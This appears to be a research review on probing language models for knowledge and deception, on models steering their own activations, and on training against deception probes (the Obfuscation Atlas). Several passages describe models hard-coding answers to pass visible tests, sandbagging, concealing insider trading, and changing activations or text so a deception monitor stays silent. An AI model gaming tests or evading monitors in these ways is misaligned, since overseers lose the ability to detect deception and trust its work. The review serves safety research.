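In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) use a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true. They turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record its activations.

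The most obvious difference between the two recordings is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope the main remaining difference is between true and false answers.

A probe then converts each recording into a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Each number is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all questions:

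- consistency: [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²
- confidence: (min{*p*⁺, *p*⁻})²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would also get a zero penalty, so the confidence penalty pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. For example, the total penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, but 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. The probe's answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 for the first pair and counts as "yes". The penalties don't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

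The researchers tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering common-sense questions. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers when corrected for bias towards one answer. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%. CCS also depended less on how the question was phrased.

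Another test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that activations can contain a right answer when the output is wrong.

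### Zero loss for any yes-or-no property

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the two penalties don't single out knowledge. Let *h* be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Suppose a probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Substituting these into the penalties gives:

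- consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0
- confidence: (min{*h*, 1 − *h*})² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0

The table compares a probe for the truth with a probe for animals.

| Question | Truth probe (*p*⁺, *p*⁻) | Animal probe (*p*⁺, *p*⁻) | Penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Can penguins fly? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

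The animal probe gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about penguins. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the one you want, you can replace each of its two probabilities with 1 minus that probability. Under a slightly corrected version of the penalties, this doesn't change the score, so for any probe there is another with the same score that gives whatever answers you choose.

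The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe. CCS takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can find a property only if the activations represent it in a simple form. Its outputs can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Within those limits, the result depends on which property stands out most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS relies on the assumption that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference and that knowledge is the next most prominent.

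### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS picks up in practice by adding distractions to film reviews and probing Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They first ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two standard label-free methods then did no better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones. The standard methods mostly identified the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes all had the same training data and differed only in their starting values.

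Farquhar and colleagues next added a character named Alice to the prompt, describing her as an expert whom everyone copies. The prompt gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, and then asked for the model's own view. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. The researchers caution that the probes might have been detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than anything like a belief of Alice's.

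That explanation doesn't fit a further experiment, in which the prompt never included Alice's opinion on the text in question. It included examples in which she answered correctly except when a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they remained accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the correct answer in this experiment.

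Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information people wanted was still in the activations. The label-free search had found something else. Some of its probes reported what a person would say, even though nobody had trained Chinchilla to get good results from a probe and no human had judged the probes' answers. We should expect language models to represent other people's opinions, because doing so helps to predict what those people write.

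Burns suggested that a network would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect far more, including features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. They also doubt that stricter consistency tests would isolate the model's knowledge, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's.

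### Criteria for a belief

If consistency is not enough, what else should researchers look for? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions to which the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and rewording a statement doesn't change it.
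- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly". The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the set also included negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Researchers can fix this by adding negations to the training data. Separating "true" from "accepted by scientists" is harder, because only settled statements are suitable as labels. LawZero faces this problem with its Predictor.

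Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. CCS relies on this test, but Alice's opinions also pass it.

A plain probe can't check the criterion of use, because testing whether a model uses a representation requires changing its activations. If researchers reversed a model's representation of "this drug is toxic" and the model still recommended the same dose, the representation would not be guiding its advice. But a model that writes what toxicologists accept also relies on its representation of what they accept, so passing this test would not establish that the representation is about the truth.

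Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have anything that meets all four criteria, and Friedl and colleagues note that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs. If they don't, a probe could still give useful predictions, but it would not be detecting a belief.

### Models that are wrong only for Bob

Since labelled probes coped with the distractions, people might train them on questions they can check and then use them on answers they can't trust. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this with 96 models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes if it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the model accepts 27 + 15 = 52 and rejects 27 + 15 = 42.

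Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer coincide, so a probe could have learned to track either. On Bob's prompts the two differ, and the best probing method mostly followed the truth. It scored 89% on a scale where 0% matches a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and 100% matches one trained and tested on Alice's prompts. It still scored 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

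Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. CCS scored 54% on the hard test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Its main advantage was supposed to be that it could use such data without labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. It learns what the probes' readings normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags unusual patterns. Given one of Alice's hard questions and one of Bob's, it rated Bob's as more unusual about 95% of the time. Such a detector can warn people that something has changed, but it can't identify the right answer.

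These results are the best evidence here that activations can reveal knowledge that the output contradicts. The conditions were favourable, because each model needed the correct answers for Alice's prompts and nobody had trained it to conceal them. The experiment separates truth from the model's output but not from human belief. People know that 27 + 15 is 42, so a probe that tracked what a competent person believes would have done just as well. Mallen and colleagues explain that it wasn't practical to use questions experts can't answer correctly, because they would have had no correct answers to score the probes against.

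Recovering information from a model's internals also doesn't show that asking the model would have failed. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both with interpretability tools and with methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs.

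### Probes for deception

More recent work tries to detect deception directly instead of detecting whether a statement is true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential 2025 example by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained several kinds of linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They tested the probes on two situations unlike the training data, in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception. The probes differed less in how well they distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones.

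In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai (who had also worked on Apollo's probes) and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind question whether a false answer is deception. The model may be playing a character who deceives a fictional manager, without intending to fool the real user.

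To test a detector, researchers need cases they know are deceptive and cases they know are honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such cases for strategic deception, the kind that serves a goal of the system. A poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably more like the dog, and so, by the same reasoning, are Mallen and colleagues' models.

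Several apparent lies turn out to have other explanations:

| Situation | What the model did | Why it may not be deception |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard whom the President asks about a security breach | It denied the breach | It described its own posture and expression, as in a novel |
| A user asks Gemma 3 a biology question and says a correct answer will help build a weapon | It chose a wrong answer | It often went on to tell the user that the answer was deliberate sabotage |
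| A prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, another company's model | It maintained that it was Qwen | The prompt may have changed what it believed |

Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like the first one often produced the guess that the writer was an AI safety researcher.

Smith and colleagues considered ways around the problem and found each incomplete. Researchers could label a case as deceptive if the model states an intention to deceive in its written reasoning. But a detector tested only on such cases might just be recognising that kind of language, in which case it wouldn't help with a model that didn't write down its plans. Researchers could instead train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to show that the model really held it, which is the original problem.

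Even with correct labels, a probe could fail if deceptive answers have nothing in common internally. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without having a feature that represents it, because it finds each move through a separate search. Deception could arise in a similar way, though Smith and colleagues don't consider this particular mechanism very plausible for language models.

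Current tests still depend heavily on instructions to deceive. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it then got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule is clear and excludes ordinary ignorance, but a probe trained this way could be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. The study also scores probes on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, to check whether they generalize.

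Probes have done badly in other 2026 tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is a recent counterpart to the experiments with Alice. It tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, most often when the researchers compared true and false answers from the same character, which prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising the role.

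In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) addressed the problem of labels by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which he verified in their written reasoning and on other tasks. When he prompted ordinary models to lie, all four of his detectors, including two activation probes, worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes became much less accurate. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). The comparison is partly unfair to the probes, because Cooney selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

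### Nanda's argument and the value of a second source

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) criticises an argument many people still give for favouring internals, that a deceptive model could presumably fake its text more easily than its computation. Nanda once accepted this argument himself. He now objects that it holds behavioural tests to a strict standard and assumes that interpretability has no equally serious problems.

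Even if a model hid nothing, its network would represent many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools that separate them make errors. Finding no sign of deception also doesn't prove there is none, because researchers may have missed it. Nanda therefore expects that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

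One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and wouldn't have to prove that nothing was hidden in the rest. Another replied that no existing explanation covers more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it is meant to explain.

Nanda argues for keeping interpretability because an imperfect second source still adds evidence if its errors differ from those of the first. Mallen and colleagues make the same point about probes. Suppose reviewers who read a model's explanations miss 20% of the false ones, and a probe misses 30%. If their errors are unrelated, only 6% of false explanations get past both. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of the true explanations, together they flag 19%.

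But a probe that tracks what people would believe is wrong in the same cases as the reviewers, so it catches none of the false explanations they miss, and 20% still get through. How much a probe adds therefore depends on whether it shares people's mistakes. The experiments with Alice put that in doubt, and the experiments with Bob couldn't test it.

Probes also need little computing power. *Probing and Steering* describes one for high-stakes conversations that rivalled monitors built from whole language models while using up to a million times less computing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that his team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now prioritises work that it can test on current models. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", and he favours combining them with other methods. *A Lie Detector Test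 for Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends using its readout as one signal among several, after showing that developers can train a model to evade it.

Another commenter on Nanda's post suggested why reading a model's internals might be more valuable in commercial products than in experiments. Companies work hard to make a chatbot's text seem friendly, while researchers do much less of this with their test models. Asking the model may therefore work better in the laboratory than in a product. This is the original argument against written explanations, and it favours activations only as long as developers don't also train the model to satisfy the probe.

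## Experiments in which models are asked to change their own activations

The probes that picked up Alice's opinions failed without any sign that the model was working against them. If a model could adjust its activations on request, it could tailor them to a reader, much as it does its words. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models can make such adjustments with their weights fixed, so any change has to come from the prompt.

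### Neurofeedback with labelled sentences

Neuroscientists use neurofeedback to teach people to change their own brain activity. For example, a person looks at pictures of spiders while a computer converts brain recordings into a fear score and displays it. The person tries to lower the score using any mental strategy, such as imagining lovely spiders.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tried a version of this on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They picked a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed set of weights that combines the activations into one score. They computed this score for sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, and labelled each sentence 1 if its score was above the median and 0 if it was below. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences in its prompt,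 which told it only that the labels measured "the activation of your brain". It then had one of three tasks:

- Reporting: predict the label of a new sentence.
- Explicit control: write a new sentence that imitates label 0 or label 1.
- Implicit control: imitate a label while the researchers supply the sentence, chosen at random.

One direction came from a probe that separates moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these have no obvious meaning. The models reported the moral direction best, and early components better than late ones, but the models did much worse than a classifier with access to all the activations.

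Control followed the same pattern. Ji-An and colleagues measured it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores under the two instructions divided by the scores' standard deviation. The effect was largest for the moral direction and generally grew in deeper layers and larger models. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could push the moral score beyond its usual range. The effect was much smaller when the sentences were supplied, and close to zero in early layers.

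Control was also imprecise. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 components moved it more than they moved other directions on average, but prompts aimed at the 128th or 512th did not. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the model can control between 32 and 128 of the 4,096 dimensions in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Even for early components, prompts aimed at something else usually moved the component more than prompts aimed at it.

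### Whether success requires access to activations

A model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 can write another kind sentence. Its moral score rises, but anyone who read the same prompt could do the same. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback* and argue that supplying a sentence for the model to process, instead of letting it write one, doesn't fully answer it. The model may be planning its own kind sentence while it processes the supplied one, and its activations may reflect that plan.

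They therefore gave four Llama and Qwen models no labelled examples. Each model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn, and was told to make the score as high as possible. The score came from a probe, but the researchers didn't tell the models what the probe measured. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a significant effect in the right direction, but every effect was small (*d* below 0.5), and the successes were mostly in one dataset and one model. On that dataset, the probe's output in the middle layer rose over the turns whether the researchers rewarded high readings, rewarded low readings or gave random scores.

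*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection directly by having one model write sentences that were scored using another model's activations. It used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text, scaled so that 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own 11 points. But both models moved other models' scores about as far. They had learned which sentences score well, and access to their own activations gave them no detectable advantage.

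When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models still showed some control. After 30 turns, the readings under instructions to raise and to lower the score differed by 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. Ji-An and colleagues were therefore right that some control exists without a choice of words, but most of the apparent control came from the words, as Aoki and colleagues suspected.

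### Thinking of aquariums while copying a sentence

Neurofeedback is a hard test because the model has to discover what the score measures. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead told models directly what to think about or not think about. He asked nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, to write a particular sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the activations on the sentence matched a pattern that represents that word.

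In every model, the match was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", but it was above the baseline after both. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction.

The LessWrong post *internal state control is a general property of llms* (2026) replicated this result in 14 open-weight models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. *Did I See It or Think It* (2026) found the same in a model that describes images. While the model wrote a fixed caption, its activations in the later layers matched a concept more closely after the instruction "imagine" than after "do not think about" for 95% to 99% of concepts. The same paper failed to reproduce another of Lindsey's findings, that planting a concept in a model's activations can make it accept as intentional a word it never chose.

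*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) reports results from the copying task on 25 open-weight models. The table shows some of the effect sizes. The unit is the standard deviation of the reading across sentences when the prompt doesn't mention the concept. Positive numbers mean the reading changed in the requested direction.

| Model | "Think about" the concept | "Do not think about" it | Think about it only at one named layer |
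|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6V | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | −0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Most models could greatly raise a concept's activation, and nearly all could set it to a requested intensity from 1 to 4. They could also concentrate it near the end of a sentence. But most could lower it only to about its level when nobody mentions the concept, and none could confine the change to a chosen layer. Larger models were not better at this, and newer ones were often worse.

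These effects are far bigger than those from neurofeedback, probably because the prompt names the concept. Reading the word "aquariums" already activates a representation of aquariums, and the instruction only has to keep it active. The LessWrong post favours Lindsey's suggestion that the instruction marks the sentence as one the attention mechanism should connect with the word. This would not require the model to know anything about its own activations, and it would explain why a model with 270 million parameters can do it.

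So a model has some control over its activations when instructed to change them. Whether it can use this control to mislead a reader depends on what it would have to change.

### The cost of changing a representation

A model can write a false sentence without disrupting its own calculations. For example, it can calculate that a drug is toxic and then write "this drug is safe", because it finishes the calculation before it writes the sentence. But if the model later uses what it wrote, such as a step in its written reasoning, a false statement could lead it to a wrong answer.

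The main reason to expect activations to be harder to shape than words is that they are steps in the model's calculation. A model that erases a toxicity signal its later layers need should also misjudge whether the text is toxic.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of such a drawback. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers identified the activation direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

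Other changes to a model's activations have no detectable effect on its performance. Kowalski and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to solve algebra problems while thinking about an unrelated concept. The extra instruction made no detectable difference to accuracy at any level of difficulty, from easy problems (96% correct) to very hard ones (11% correct). In the copying task, the concept was strongest on punctuation and words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the network has spare capacity there, because these tokens need little information of their own.

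This doesn't refute the argument that a model can't easily remove a concept it needs, since adding an unneeded concept is different. But it shows that activations can hold content that plays no part in the task, and a probe may be reading that content.

### A probe that fails at no cost to the model

Suppose a network has two activations, *a* and *b*. Both are 1 if a drug is toxic and 0 if it is safe. The network's verdict depends only on *a*, while a probe reads only *b*.

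| Case | *a* | *b* | Network's verdict | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic drug | 1 | 1 | Toxic | Toxic |
| Safe drug | 0 | 0 | Safe | Safe |
| Toxic drug, *b* altered | 1 | 0 | Toxic | Safe |
| Toxic drug, *a* altered | 0 | 1 | Safe | Toxic |

The probe is right about every ordinary drug, so its accuracy doesn't show that it reads *b* instead of *a*, the number the network uses. Setting *b* to 0 makes the probe fail, but the network still gives the correct verdict. The argument that a network can't change its activations without harming its verdicts therefore applies to *a*, but not to the number the probe reads.

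A probe that averages both numbers and reports "toxic" if the average is above 0.5 also classifies every ordinary drug correctly, but it can still be wrong. If *b* can fall to −1 while *a* stays at 1, the average is 0, the same as for a safe drug. A second detector could flag the disagreement between *a* and *b*, which never happens normally, as Mallen and colleagues' detector flagged unusual patterns on Bob's prompts. In a real network, however, the same fact may be spread over thousands of activations, and nobody has a list of which ones should agree.

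### Checking whether a model uses a representation

Researchers can find out which number matters by changing one and watching the output, as Cohen and colleagues did with their chemistry network. In the toxic-drug rows of the table, altering *a* changes the verdict but altering *b* doesn't, so the network isn't using *b*.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues, in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, argue that nobody can claim to have interpreted a model's workings without a successful intervention of this kind. If a model completes "Rome is in" with "France", multiplying some activation vectors by suitable numbers should change the answer to "Italy" without affecting other possible words, and should involve as few vectors as possible. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of intervention in safety tests, in some of which a model's activations represented the idea that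 the situation was fake. Removing that representation could bring out malicious behaviour not otherwise seen, which is evidence that the representation had been influencing what the model did.

Researchers can use the same method to check a model's reports about itself. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the neurofeedback reporting task while altering the internal state the models were reporting on. The reports changed with that state, which would not happen if the models were only matching patterns in the text.

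These checks can mislead in both directions. If the network answered "toxic" whenever either number was 1, changing one at a time would have no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it used neither. Ji-An and colleagues point out that large changes can also push activations to values that never occur naturally. Researchers may then learn little from the network's response about how it normally works.

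A probe can also pass the check and still be easy to fool. If researchers lower both *a* and *b*, the verdict changes to "safe", so the probe that averages them appears to read something the network uses. The network does use *a*, but changing *b* alone can still move the probe's reading without affecting the verdict. Developers therefore need to show that the probe reads only what the network uses, which is much harder.

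### Moving a reading and hiding a calculation

The copying experiments show that a prompt can change a model's activations along a particular direction. Hiding a calculation would require more, because the model would have to keep using a fact and perform as well as before, while making the fact undetectable to anyone reading its activations, even with a newly trained probe.

When Kowalski and colleagues told models not to think about a concept, several kinds of monitor mostly failed to detect it. But a model can copy a sentence about a crowded bus without thinking about a forbidden concept such as bread. If the representation of bread fell to its usual level, the monitors may have correctly indicated that the model wasn't using it. Even a failed attempt to suppress a thought can leave traces. When a model failed to do this as instructed, Gurnee and colleagues found "damn" among the words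 active inside it.

In a more demanding test, the LessWrong replication prompted two Qwen3 models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and to conceal this from the user. In some prompts, it added that a researcher was reading the model's activations with a deception probe, and asked the model to keep the probe's score as low as possible. Qwen3-32B still deliberately gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions, and the probe's score didn't fall.

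This fits the argument that changing its activations would make a model's answers worse, but nobody checked whether the model needed the information the probe detected. Baldelli and colleagues' tests suggest a simpler explanation, which is that models have little deliberate control over a monitor's score. The researchers supplied sentences that a monitor would flag, such as a deceptive answer, and asked eight models to raise or lower the monitor's score. Since the sentence was fixed, lowering the score could not have made the answer worse. Averaged over six monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed, with or without written reasoning beforehand. One model raised it by about a point. The monitors' scores drifted by tens of points as the conversations grew longer, whatever feedback the models received.

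These models apparently failed because they lacked the ability, not because success had a drawback for them. A lack of ability protects us less than a drawback would, since abilities can change. None of the models in the two tests had more than 32 billion parameters, and the prompts gave them only a few turns of practice or none. Kowalski and colleagues also found that two Olmo models became better at controlling their activations during ordinary training, which did not target that skill. Training against a probe could produce much larger changes.

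## The Obfuscation Atlas: training a model against a deception probe

Asking a model to lower a probe's score had little effect. Training is a harder test because it changes the model's weights. Developers have a reason to train against a deception probe, since models rewarded for results sometimes learn to cheat in unexpected ways, and the probe might catch cheating that nobody knew to look for. But the model might instead learn to evade the probe and keep cheating. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied when each outcome occurs. Earlier studies had also found that training can make activations mislead monitors, but in artificial settings that directly rewarded harmful output.

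### A coding task with a visible test

Each task asks for a short Python function and shows the model a test that the function must pass. One task asks for the sum of the cubes of the first *n* odd numbers, and its test checks that the answer for *n* = 2 is 28. The model can write the general formula, *n*²(2*n*² − 1), or hard-code the answer by writing a function that always returns 28. Both functions pass the test and earn the same reward, but the hard-coded one is wrong for every other *n*. Taufeeque and colleagues used further tests, hidden from the model, to find out which functions really worked.

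The Obfuscation Atlas trained its deception probes on chat conversations, not code. The model reads a true or false answer, such as "The sky is green", then a question about whether it responded truthfully, then a pre-written "Yes". A probe learns to distinguish the model's activations on an accurate "Yes" from those on a false one. Some probes learned from simple facts and others from a mixture of existing deception datasets. Before the model was trained against them, the probes were good at detecting hard-coded answers.

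The training score had three parts:

- a reward for passing the visible test
- a penalty that grew with the probe's score, read from the model in training
- a cost for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence (how far the probabilities of different texts have shifted)

The researchers varied the weights of the penalty and the KL term, and also trained models without the probe. The models included Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion).

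### Four outcomes

To find out why a probe had not flagged the trained model's text, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the probe on that model's activations. They then gave the same text to the original model and ran the same probe on its activations.

| Outcome | Function | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Works in general | Silent | Silent |
| Open deception | Hard-coded | Alarm | Alarm |
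| Changed activations | Hard-coded | Silent | Alarm |
| Changed text | Hard-coded, with a justification | Silent | Silent |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the last two outcomes "obfuscated activations" and "obfuscated policy". Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prefer the word "circumvention", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal and training can produce these results without any such intent. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops ways to train models through their internals.

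Some models' activations changed under ordinary reinforcement learning, when the score did not include the probe, while changes in the text appeared once the score included the probe's penalty. As the researchers increased the weights on the probe penalty and the KL penalty, more of the models became honest.

### Drift without a penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the changed activations to representation drift. Training adjusts the weights to earn more reward, which also changes the activations for any given text. The probe stays fixed, so the combination of activations it measures may no longer indicate deception. Researchers can measure the drift by giving the same text to the model from before training and the model from after, then comparing the probe's scores.

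Drift can ruin a probe's accuracy, which is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites an average of 0.376 from the Atlas experiments, for four models whose training never used the probe, tested on data from a different domain. On average, these probes ranked examples wrongly more often than correctly, although the results varied widely.

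Such a failure has at least two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that the activations still contain the information, but in a different arrangement. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Correcting for a rotation of the activations undid about half of the drift, and a somewhat more general correction undid the rest. Developers can handle this kind of drift by recalibrating the probe during training.

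Taufeeque and colleagues describe the drift in their task as a change of belief. A model that has often been rewarded for hard-coding may come to represent it as an acceptable way to answer. Its activations then show no sign of lying when it "confirms" that it responded truthfully. The probe would be reading the model's belief correctly, and recalibrating it on ordinary lies would not make it flag hard-coding. Developers would still be wrong to assume that unflagged code works.

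A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu trained models on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is rewarded for telling it to an ally and giving the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma 2 that always lied to rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, but the truth was clearly recoverable. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the Atlas results.

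In the runs without a penalty, nobody had selected the activations for how they look to a reader, and the probe still became misleading.

### Why the penalty acts on the text

*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that the penalty for triggering the probe added an incentive only to change the text, although one would expect it to favour activations that look innocent too. The activations did change, but through drift that occurred with or without the penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that theory predicts this result for policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms normally used for language models.

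Let *y* be a response, *π*(*y*) the probability that the model writes it, *r*(*y*) its task reward, *s*(*y*) the probe's score and *λ* the weight of the penalty. Leaving the KL cost aside, training tries to raise the average of *r*(*y*) − *λs*(*y*). The weights affect this average in two ways, because they determine which responses the model writes and also which activations it has for a given response. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the general formula for such cases. Here the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

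E[(*r*(*y*) − *λs*(*y*)) ∇ log *π*(*y*)] − *λ* E[∇*s*(*y*)]

where E is an average over the model's responses and ∇ means the effect of small changes in the weights. The term on the left makes high-scoring responses more probable. The term on the right lowers the probe's score for a response whose words stay the same.

A policy-gradient method computes only the left-hand term:

1. The model writes a batch of responses, and the probe scores each one.
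2. The software subtracts the penalty from the task reward and treats the result as a plain number, like a mark from a human rater.
3. It adjusts the weights to make responses with high totals more probable and those with low totals less probable.
4. It never works out how the weights produced the probe's score, so it can't adjust them to lower the score for the same words.

All the responses in a batch come from the same weights, so if two responses to one task get different probe scores, the difference comes from their text. The software never compares how two versions of the model process the same text, which leaves no basis for selecting the version that looks more innocent to the probe.

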